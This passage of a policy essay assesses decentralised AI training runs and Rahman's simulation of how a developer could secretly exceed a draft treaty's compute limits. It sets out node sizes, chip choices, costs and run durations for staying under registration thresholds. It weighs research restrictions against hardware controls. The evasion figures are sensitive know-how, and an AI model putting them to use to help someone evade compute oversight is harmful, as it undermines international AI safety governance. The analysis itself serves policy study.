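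| Participants | Up to 14 nodes at once, by invitation, on different continents | Up to 20 at once and at least 70 in all, open to anyone | About 60 at once and 330 in all, open to anyone, plus Pluralis's own machines |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip | One consumer or workstation graphics card |
| Connections | Ordinary internet | At most 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Median of 703 megabits per second down |
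| Time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% | Chips busy 54% of the time |

### Quality compared with models trained in one place

For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect reduced the traffic with only DiLoCo and 8-bit rounding. Each node worked alone for about 38 minutes, completing 100 local steps, and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging results. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B is a reasonable comparison, though it took about 40% more computing by the standard formula. *Covenant-72B* reports that INTELLECT-1 scored 44.8% on a set of difficult science questions and LLaMA-2-7B scored 45.1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, it reports 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 41.7% for LLaMA-2-7B. Epoch AI considers the loss of quality modest, because INTELLECT-1 was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computing.

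A large run can also produce a poor model. In 2025 Nous Research, a start-up that releases its models openly, trained Consilience 40B on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and did worse than the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on every test in the comparison. Covenant AI, which ran those tests, had an interest in the result. But Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* also presents the run mainly as proof that training at this size was possible, and announces a move "from provability to performance".

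Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1% on MMLU. K2 Diamond, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in one cluster with slightly more computing power, scored 65.5%, and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B scored 80.6% at choosing the most likely ending for a passage, below K2 Diamond's 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%.

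These results make it hard to argue that internet training only works for toy models, but they don't measure how much the slow connections reduced quality. Developers have become better at choosing training text since LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023, and that improvement could hide a sizeable loss from the slow connections. *Covenant-72B* acknowledges that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

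Pluralis came closer to a controlled test. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared Pluralis-8B with a reference model trained on the same text in a single cluster. The reference model had a slightly lower loss throughout its run, which covered 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. However, both models used the same compressed activations and partial averaging of replicas, so the gap reflects only the effect of unreliable and mismatched machines, not any harm from the compression itself.

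For the same nominal computing power, the Pluralis network processed tokens 63% as fast as a cluster of H100s training a standard model of similar size. The network's chips did useful arithmetic at 24% of their nominal speed.

### Who took part and who was in charge

The participants who trained Covenant-72B did not use hobbyist hardware, though accounts of such runs can give that impression. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that a few dozen anonymous participants trained the model on home internet connections. They may have used such connections, but each participant had eight B200s. Eight B200s have about the nominal speed of 18 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the draft agreement's registration threshold of 16. Twenty participants together had about 360 H100-equivalents.

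Pluralis deliberately excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to show that it could manage without them. Over half of the contributors' machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. But many were probably not home computers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming PC has. The machines may also have been less scattered than the word "internet" suggests. Half had a network delay of 28 milliseconds or less. If that is the round-trip time, light in an optical fibre could travel at most about 2,800 kilometres each way.

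Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power, probably around half. The machines running the first and last stages of the model were all its own and made up 30% of the network's nominal speed. It kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. The entire network, including Pluralis's machines, had a nominal speed equal to about 40 H100s.

Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join Pluralis's network, 404 never got a machine in, mostly because the company had capped the number of contributors at 60. That shows some unmet demand, but only a few tens of addresses were active on a typical day, and nobody knows how many people would join a network a hundred times as large.

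Someone was still in charge of the runs that were open to anyone. A Pluralis server checked each machine, assigned it a part of the model and issued a credential that expired unless the company renewed it. In the Covenant run, software called a validator scored the participants' updates and chose which ones to include, and everybody exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare. A regulator could have approached an identifiable company in either case.

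Events after the Covenant run suggest that such a network might survive without its organiser. Covenant AI had used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for computing work. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI left on 9 April 2026 after a dispute with Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, whom it accused of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, says that other participants then restarted Covenant AI's three projects from the public code without a central operator. Restarting the software is much easier than finishing another large model, but it means that the organiser's departure was not enough to shut the projects down.

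The same group announced a run with 1 trillion parameters for May 2026. The announcement shows only that the group hopes to train at that scale, and BlockEden.xyz pointed out that almost all research on these methods had stopped at 70 billion parameters.

0G Labs (2026), another blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit per second. That model would have more parameters than Covenant-72B, although the amount of training text matters just as much. Epoch AI did not count it among the largest runs in its review of the field five months later. In March 2026 the company said it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights and test results at the end. Until then, outsiders have little to check the claim against.

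### Post-training with INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the main example of post-training over the internet. More than 800 nodes contributed to it, mostly by generating attempts at problems, and Epoch AI called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. Generating attempts takes little coordination, so the increase from the 14 nodes that trained INTELLECT-1 is less impressive than it looks.

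Most of INTELLECT-2's ability came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released, and which Prime Intellect used as its starting point. Only the improvement over QwQ-32B is evidence for the decentralised training method. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. Epoch AI believes that INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralised runs, but Prime Intellect could equally have centralised the training because a single cluster was still the better option when available.

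### Growth and distance from the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralised training projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The computing used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computing than it took to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

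Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen, because the networks would run out of chips first. Growing 20-fold a year for five and a half years would multiply the computing used by about 14 million. Judging by the size of other decentralised networks, Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs might use between 50 and 5,000 times more computing than they do now. The lower figure is based on Folding@home, a volunteer project, and the upper one on Bitcoin.

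The Bitcoin comparison is based on the value of the network's equipment. Epoch AI puts this at $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train models, so the comparison assumes that people would invest as much in AI training as they have in Bitcoin. The world has enough chips, with about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of that total. Epoch AI thinks many of those chips could sit idle for long periods, but that a decentralised project would only ever get a fraction of them.

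I would not want a regulator to lean heavily on the growth rate.

Growth of 600,000-fold over five full years would be about 14 times a year rather than 20, and the earliest runs were so small that large multiples were easy to reach. Epoch AI also says the current pace could last three to six years, but at 20 times a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, so growth would have to slow to last that long. Growth already looks slower in more recent runs. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience 40B, and Pluralis-8B used less than either.

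The networks may also be further behind in speed than Epoch AI reported. It put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. *Covenant-72B* gives enough detail to check this. In each round, 20 participants took 30 steps with 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 236 million tokens altogether, and a round lasted 21 minutes and 10 seconds (1,270 seconds). That gives

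6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 2.36 × 10^8 / 1,270 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

which is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure and about 3,700 times below the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate that the largest networks could expand at least 30-fold fits the lower speed, since Folding@home was 30 times as fast as that.

### What volunteers have pooled

Folding@home borrows volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. At its peak in 2020, it had about 280,000 graphics cards and a speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

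Folding@home could not have done this. Its servers give each volunteer a separate piece of work, so the volunteers' machines don't need to exchange anything, whereas replicas of a language model have to share their updates throughout the run. Replicas also need far more memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, one replica of Covenant-72B needs about 870 gigabytes. Pluralis avoids that problem by splitting the model across machines, but it still required a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, which would exclude many volunteers. The 2 × 10^25 FLOP figure also excludes the loss of quality from using many replicas. If the naive sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes applied, it would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in one place.

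Graphics cards have improved a lot since 2020, when Folding@home averaged less than 9 trillion operations per second per card and the whole project had roughly the nominal speed of 2,500 H100s. Machines in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B averaged about 370 trillion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because protein simulations need more precise numbers than AI training does, but 280,000 volunteers with modern cards would clearly supply much more computing power. They would need a reason to take part, and people who donate computer time to medical research might not donate it to an AI company.

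### Training across a company's own sites

Large companies have trained much bigger models across several sites. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, these include OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google DeepMind's first Gemini model. These runs are weak evidence of what a network of small sites could do, because the companies connect a few very large data centres with private optical fibre. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion.

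With connections like these, distance slows training very little. NVIDIA ran training for Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 chips divided between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In an article about its own training software, it reports reaching over 96% of the speed of a single site. Many of the sites that companies plan to join are much closer together. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. It expected them to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

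Monitoring these companies is also a different problem. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier training, even if a run is split between several sites. Each site is still too big to hide, and laying fibre between them requires conspicuous construction. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument because it needs less communication between sites.

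### Who does the research and why

The large companies are interested in distributed training mainly because the electricity available at any single site is limited. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to train frontier models over the public internet, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. But these companies publish much of the research that the smaller groups use, including DiLoCo.

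Start-ups mostly want to train large models without owning a large data centre. Prime Intellect wants to use cheap, idle chips wherever they are, and accepts connections as slow as 200 megabits per second to do so. Pluralis is more concerned with ownership. In its system, each contributor holds only one part of the model, and the company is developing ways to stop anyone from extracting the whole. The people who supplied the computing power could then share any revenue from the model. Nous Research says its mission is to make the best AI open to everyone.

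The blockchain side of the field also involves a lot of money. BlockEden.xyz reports that the cryptocurrency token linked to the Covenant run reached a market value of over $1.5 billion, and that the planned trillion-parameter run would have coincided with an American regulator's review of an investment fund based on Bittensor. Organisers can profit from announcing a record, which is a good reason to wait for test results before accepting the claim. Another company, Gensyn, opened a marketplace for AI computing in April 2026 and reported capacity equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s on the first day, though chips offered for hire are not necessarily working together on one model.

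Academics often work alongside these companies. Researchers at the Montreal institute Mila, for example, helped train Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, both present wider access to AI training as a central aim, so that people outside a few rich companies can build large models. A restriction on this research would therefore affect many people who have no interest in evading a treaty.

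## Estimating what a network of small unregistered sites could train

No well-documented training run over the internet has passed 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban in MIRI's draft agreement would begin. Nobody is known to have built a secret network for training either, so any estimate of what one could achieve is an extrapolation. The most detailed estimate comes from Rahman, who wrote a simulator that extrapolates the efficiency losses measured in small experiments to networks of up to several thousand sites. The simulator and its code are online, so anyone can change the assumptions.

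### The evader in the simulation

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who wants to train a model above a legal limit while the authorities look for signs of illegal training. The developer reports nothing and keeps every site too small to need registration. Each node has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, and the nodes communicate over consumer connections of 100 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay. The simulation covers only pretraining, because it is the hardest phase to spread over slow connections.

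The delay makes almost no difference, because sending the data takes far longer than 100 milliseconds. The choice of chip matters more. An 80-gigabyte A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, costs about $7,000 in Rahman's price list. It has the same memory as an H100 but a third of the speed, so fifty fit under the limit, and together they can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. The GH200, at $28,000, is as fast as an H100 and has up to 144 gigabytes of memory.

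Rahman gives the developer 740 days. Training for too long is a mistake, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money may finish first. A formula from Epoch AI gives the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. At current rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year), the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the draft agreement would slow growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives

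T = 1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1 / 0.493 ≈ 2.03 years.

Software accounts for most of that sum, so an evader would have more time if a ban on algorithms research worked better than Rahman assumes. If software improved by only 20% a year, the formula would give 3.7 years.

### From operations to model quality

The simulator describes each run with three quantities. The largest is the number of operations the chips perform for training, C = 6ND. Multiplying it by an efficiency factor, η, gives the local-equivalent compute, which is how much computing would have done the same job in a single cluster:

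C_local = C × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each part of η is a number between 0 and 1:

- η_H is the penalty for exchanging data infrequently. Rahman models it as 1 − α log₁₀ H, where H is the number of local steps and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps cost about 9%.
- η_comp is the penalty for compressing the updates. At the 150-fold compression that Rahman assumes, it is 0.99.
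- η_rep is the penalty for replicas that drift apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- η_act is the penalty for compressing activations, and it applies only when a copy of the model is split across several nodes.

The last quantity corrects for training a small model on too much text, which nodes with little memory force a developer to do. Rahman's figures imply that the best ratio is about 26 tokens per parameter. A second factor, χ, expresses the waste beyond that:

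C_quality = C_local × χ

This quality-adjusted compute is the amount of well-allocated computing in a single data centre that would give an equally good model.

### What the networks cost and deliver

Rahman used the simulator to find the cheapest hardware for several targets, four of which are shown in the table. The column for operations performed is the local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target (local-equivalent FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Parameters | η | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted compute |
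|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2, each with 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 91 billion | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34, each with 16 GH200s | $31 million | 160 billion | 0.37 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625, each with 50 A100s | $441 million | 250 billion | 0.15 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706, each with 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 180 billion | 0.39 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

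The nodes in the two middle rows have enough memory to require registration under a later version of the draft, which limits memory as well as speed.

The top row is simple enough to rework by hand. Two nodes have 32 H100s, each capable of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 740 days is about 6.4 × 10^7 seconds. At full speed, the chips could perform

32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 6.4 × 10^7 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

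In this row the chips perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations, so Rahman must be assuming that they do useful work at about 40% of their peak speed. This is more cautious than the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume for a single cluster.

The simulator's efficiency factor can also be approximately reproduced. With 18 local steps and α = 0.05, η_H is 0.94. Charles and colleagues' measurements imply that doubling the number of replicas requires about 18% more computing, which makes η_rep 0.85 for two replicas. Multiplying these by 0.99 for compression gives 0.79, compared with 0.80 in the simulator. For 34 nodes, the same method gives 0.40, compared with 0.37 in the simulator. Because the simulator's replica penalty comes from the same experiments, this agreement shows only that Rahman applied the published trend consistently.

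Thirty-two chips at $25,000 each cost $800,000, and Rahman roughly doubles this to allow for servers and networking. Electricity, premises and staff are extra.

### Breaking a limit is cheaper than Rahman's prices suggest

Rahman concludes that a developer could evade the draft agreement for $1.6 million, the EU AI Act for $31 million and California's SB 53 for $3.8 billion. MIRI repeats the last figure as the approximate cost of passing the highest threshold now in law. But these figures are the cost of reaching each threshold in local-equivalent compute, which is measured after deducting for inefficiency. The rules count operations. Scher and colleagues' definition, for example, covers the total operations in a run, with no such deduction.

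At 40% of peak speed, a node of 16 H100s performs about 8.1 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. In that time, 13 such nodes would pass 10^25 operations and 124 would pass 10^26. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost about $10 million for 13 nodes and $100 million for 124. The two nodes in the top row would break the draft's ban about 15 months into their run.

A developer would have no reason to do this just to break a rule, so what matters is how good a model the money buys. The returns diminish steeply as the network grows. Going from 34 nodes to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. In the largest run, a model with 180 billion parameters is trained on about 235 trillion tokens, or 1,300 per parameter, which is 51 times the ideal ratio. Less than a tenth of the run's 2.5 × 10^26 operations contribute to the model's quality.

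This comparison is somewhat too harsh, for two reasons. The simulator minimised the cost of reaching a given local-equivalent total, so a developer who aimed for quality could probably get more from $3.8 billion with a different arrangement. Also, as Rahman points out, companies deliberately exceed the ideal ratio to get models that are cheap to run. That is a good reason to use 1.3 times the ideal amount of text, as in the top row, but hardly a reason to use 51 times.

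### Would the result match a frontier model?

The simulation's figures do not support Rahman's claim that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", or the phrase "frontier-level" in MIRI's summary. Rahman's table gives an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A network of 2,880 nodes, costing $2.3 billion, reaches this total in local-equivalent compute, but its quality-adjusted compute is only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third as much. Even the $3.8 billion network has less quality-adjusted compute than the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

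Other frontier models are further beyond what Rahman's largest network could train. The thousandfold gap that Epoch AI found between the largest training runs over the internet and Grok 4 implies that Grok 4 used a few times 10^26 FLOP, at least ten times the quality-adjusted figure for that network. Epoch AI describes a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as typical of the previous generation, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the computing used in frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than 100 times as much as Rahman's network in quality-adjusted terms.

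A new model trained this way would still be much better than GPT-4. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2026, that compounds to a factor of about 50. An evader could use any published improvement, but so could frontier companies, which also have unpublished improvements of their own. Better methods therefore make the evader's model more dangerous without closing the gap with the frontier.

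For someone enforcing the draft agreement, its training limit may be a more useful comparison than the frontier. If the agreement worked, nobody could lawfully pretrain a new model with 10^24 FLOP or more. The $31 million network would train a model with more than six times that much computing, about twice what was used for DeepSeek-V3. Its owner would have the best new model in the world, though not necessarily a better one than those that existed before the agreement.

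### How far to trust the extrapolation

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, but the largest networks here have up to 250 times as many replicas. This matters less for the 10^24 run, which has only two replicas, a number researchers have tested many times, and a model not much larger than Covenant-72B. The estimates for the larger runs depend heavily on how drift behaves with many replicas.

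Experiments from late 2026 used more than 16 replicas, but only with small models. *SPICE* (2026) describes a system in which each replica exchanges part of its parameters with a few others. With four partners each, going from 8 to 128 replicas raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter model by 10.3%. The loss rose by only 1.3% when each replica had half as many partners as there were replicas, but at 128 replicas this means 64 partners and correspondingly more traffic. Charles and colleagues' formula would predict a rise of 3.3%. By the same formula, making up for a 1.3% rise would take about 30% more computing, and making up for a 10.3% rise would take about seven times more. The design of the exchange could therefore determine whether a network of a hundred nodes is worth building.

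Rahman's penalties may also be too high. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for the local training steps with 8 to 96 replicas. Adding replicas always made the model worse for a fixed amount of training, but at 96 replicas the best rules lost up to 6% less than existing methods, relative to ordinary data-parallel training. The gap to ordinary training also narrowed as models and datasets grew. *MuLoCo* similarly reports better models than DiLoCo at several sizes after replacing AdamW with a newer rule called Muon. Rahman's penalties come mostly from older experiments that used AdamW, so an evader in 2026 could probably do better than the simulator predicts, at least with tens of nodes.

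The assumption that chips stay busy at 100 megabits per second seems reasonable for networks that compress their updates as heavily as Covenant-72B did. Without such compression, the trade-off between chip use and model quality is harsher. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), eight workers with one A100 each exchanged data only within small groups. This kept the chips busy 49% of the time at 100 megabits per second and 66% at 200, but the workers' copies of the model drifted further apart and predicted text less well.

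The 10^26 row is the least convincing. Its 75,296 chips could perform 9.5 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, so the table's figure of 2.5 × 10^26 means they run at 2.7% of their peak speed, compared with about 40% in every other row. This is probably because the network splits each copy of the model between two nodes, which have to send activations over a slow line at every step. Its efficiency factor is also oddly high, at 0.39 with 2,353 replicas, while the 625-node network's is only 0.15. The split network exchanges updates every three steps instead of every 19, and the simulator seems to apply a much smaller penalty for drift when exchanges are frequent. No experiment has tested that with thousands of replicas. The trend Charles and colleagues measured with 30 steps between exchanges would give a factor of about 0.16 and reduce the local-equivalent compute from 10^26 to around 4 × 10^25.

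Rahman acknowledges that this part is uncertain. Under conservative assumptions, splitting a model into eight stages would leave η_act at about 0.56, and quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 nodes would be 49% lower than the best guess. The formula behind χ is also uncertain because researchers fitted it to runs of at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so its results could be too high or too low.

A developer could run out of new text before running out of chips. Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good new text and acknowledges that the largest runs need "tens of trillions" of unique tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. In the table, the 10^25 run already uses about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1-405B, and the 10^26 run uses 235 trillion, which is more than Rahman acknowledges. A developer would have to repeat the same text many times, and the model learns less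 from each repetition. The quality-adjusted figure for the largest run is therefore too high, by an amount the simulator doesn't calculate.

Rahman also assumes that all nodes finish each round together. In practice some would be late or break down, but this is one of the less serious simplifications. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets sites continue without waiting for one another, completed one training job more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation did. Avraham and colleagues found that the replicas of each part of Pluralis-8B drifted furthest apart in the first third of the training run and then moved closer together, and that failed exchanges had no measurable effect on the training loss. Pluralis-8B had far fewer replicas than Rahman's larger networks, but its machines were probably less reliable than those a single owner would choose.

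Two years is a long time to keep a network secret, so an evader might prefer to finish sooner. The networks in the table are the cheapest that reach their targets in 740 days, so in a quarter of that time they would get about a quarter of the way, and the two-node network would reach only about 3 × 10^23. They therefore don't support Rahman's claim that the networks would exceed the thresholds "by wide margins" even in six months. A faster run needs more nodes, which increases drift. Reaching 10^24 in local-equivalent compute in six months would take about nine nodes and $7 million if drift followed Charles and colleagues' trend. Rahman's broader point therefore still holds for the smallest target, but the network would cost four or five times as much.

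Only the largest networks would have trouble getting the chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million. The 10^26 network would need computing power equal to 61% of Europe's total. The 10^25 network would need 544 chips, which is a large order for an unknown buyer but a tiny fraction of the world's supply.

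Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft agreement, and calls the people who drafted it "my colleagues" in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Scher gave extensive feedback on the simulation, and Rahman commented on the draft agreement. MIRI amended the draft after the simulation exposed a weakness in it, so the simulation was not simply a defence of the institute's proposal. But MIRI also argues that governments should act soon and restrict this research, and that argument is stronger if distributed training is a serious threat.

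The work has had little outside scrutiny. It appeared at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rather than in the main programme, and no independent group seems to have published a replication. Epoch AI's review is the best outside check, though it isn't fully independent, since it inspired the simulator and Scher commented on it. Epoch AI also concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, and it estimates a smaller replica penalty than Rahman does. With 34 nodes, Epoch AI's rate would waste about half the computing, while the simulator deducts 63% for drift and the smaller penalties combined.

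The evidence supports the 10^24 estimate fairly well and makes the 10^25 estimate plausible to within a factor of two or three, but the 10^26 estimate is closer to a guess.

### Post-training an existing model

An evader who wants a capable model has little reason to pretrain one. Anybody can download Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's $3.8 billion network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, also downloadable, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, which is close to what the $31 million network would deliver after two years.

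Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, but believe the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training can prevent large modifications.

The draft's figures cast doubt on this. A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit in 73 days at half its peak speed, or in 91 days at Rahman's 40%. Over the full 740 days, it could reach at least eight times the limit with only $500,000 worth of chips and no connection to any other site.

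The 73-day estimate is for the simplest kind of post-training, in which the model learns from text prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because chips run far below their peak speed while generating attempts. If they averaged 10% of peak speed, a single node would need a year. The developer could shorten this by adding nodes that only generate attempts.

Memory is a tighter constraint. With 1,280 gigabytes, a node can fully retrain a model of up to roughly 100 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, the starting point for INTELLECT-2, needs about 384 gigabytes and would fit easily. Llama 3.1-405B would need almost 4,900 gigabytes, so a developer would have to split it across at least four nodes or retrain only a small share of its parameters.

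The ability that a given amount of post-training adds is much less certain than the time it takes. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which the company made by post-training DeepSeek-V3, gives a rough idea. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Rahman puts V3 at 3.3 × 10^24. The difference, 7 × 10^23, is several times the draft's limit, but it could easily be wrong by half because both estimates are rounded. One permitted node would need about 17 months for that many operations at the draft's utilisation. Eight nodes would need about two months if they lost no time to communication, but they would lose a good deal because V3 is far too large for one node.

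The limit might therefore stop a single small cluster from quickly repeating a step as large as the one from V3 to R1, but not from making smaller changes that are still illegal. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new, much more effective post-training method would be a major risk to the agreement. Rahman's simulation doesn't cover this route. Restricting research on distributed training would not prevent these violations, because they can take place entirely on two servers in one room.

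## Deciding whether to restrict the research

A government worried about secret training networks could restrict research into the methods, regulate the chips those networks need, or stop trying to limit computing power and regulate how people use AI instead. The choice depends partly on how dangerous further AI development is, and experts disagree widely about this. It also depends on how much restricting research could still achieve now that so many of the methods are public, which can be roughly estimated using Rahman's simulation.

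### The argument for restriction

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power, so developers could still advance AI under a treaty that limited only computing power.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the largest cluster that a government could safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also jump with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

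This argument is about algorithms in general, and it doesn't apply directly to distributed training, which needs at least as much computing as ordinary training. The argument for restricting distributed training is that inspectors have to find chips before they can check them. Scher and colleagues consider dangerous training much harder to prevent when the chips are in many small clusters far apart. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

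*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided to. One is distributed training, which Barnett expects to be difficult to reverse. It could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, and it would also make states more likely to refuse international inspections. Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, an argument that doesn't require anyone to want a halt today.

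Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement, so the paper isn't independent support for it. Uncertainty about points of no return also justifies light precautions much more easily than burdensome ones, and the steps Barnett recommends for now are fairly light: tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing monitoring technology, following what AI systems can do, and talking to other governments. Research restrictions would come later, under the regime these steps are meant to keep possible. Until then, researchers would keep publishing methods, which nobody could withdraw once they were out.

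### Regulating the hardware instead

Rahman takes the threat very seriously, but the remedies in the simulation paper all concern chips and detection. Rahman assesses six countermeasures, none of which is restricting research, and recommends four: a chip registry with location checks, whistleblower programmes, a memory limit for unregistered clusters, and challenge inspections. Rahman rates the burden of these four on everyone else as low or very low.

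Rules about hardware are attractive because they work against a method whether or not its inventor published it, and because they don't require officials to decide which papers are dangerous.

Better distributed training methods can weaken controls on hardware. Rahman points out that techniques for mixing different chips would let an evader supplement registered hardware with older chips that no registry covers. Barnett would respond to advances in distributed training with a memory limit. If that failed, governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies target the networks. These steps become more intrusive as the methods improve, so a government that leaves the research alone may need more intrusive enforcement later.

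A restriction on research might also slow evaders down while governments wait for chips with built-in governance features. Ansari cites an estimate that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

Hardware controls can harm civil liberties too. Ansari warns that they could expose what customers do with their computers, give the few countries that make advanced chips power over everyone else, and help established companies or authoritarian governments suppress open research. A government that chooses them over research restrictions would still need safeguards against abuse.

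### Is the threat exaggerated?

Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. A government could track the chip purchases of the few companies able to train frontier models, and cloud providers could share what they know about customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Transformer added that even small sites would need huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers.

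The point about cables is weaker now that participants have trained Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections. Someone still has to buy all the chips for a frontier model, so the point about ownership holds for those models.

But Heim and Pilz were talking only about frontier models, and the draft agreement's limit is much lower. They could be right that nobody can secretly train a frontier model, and Rahman could also be right that two small sites could exceed the limit.

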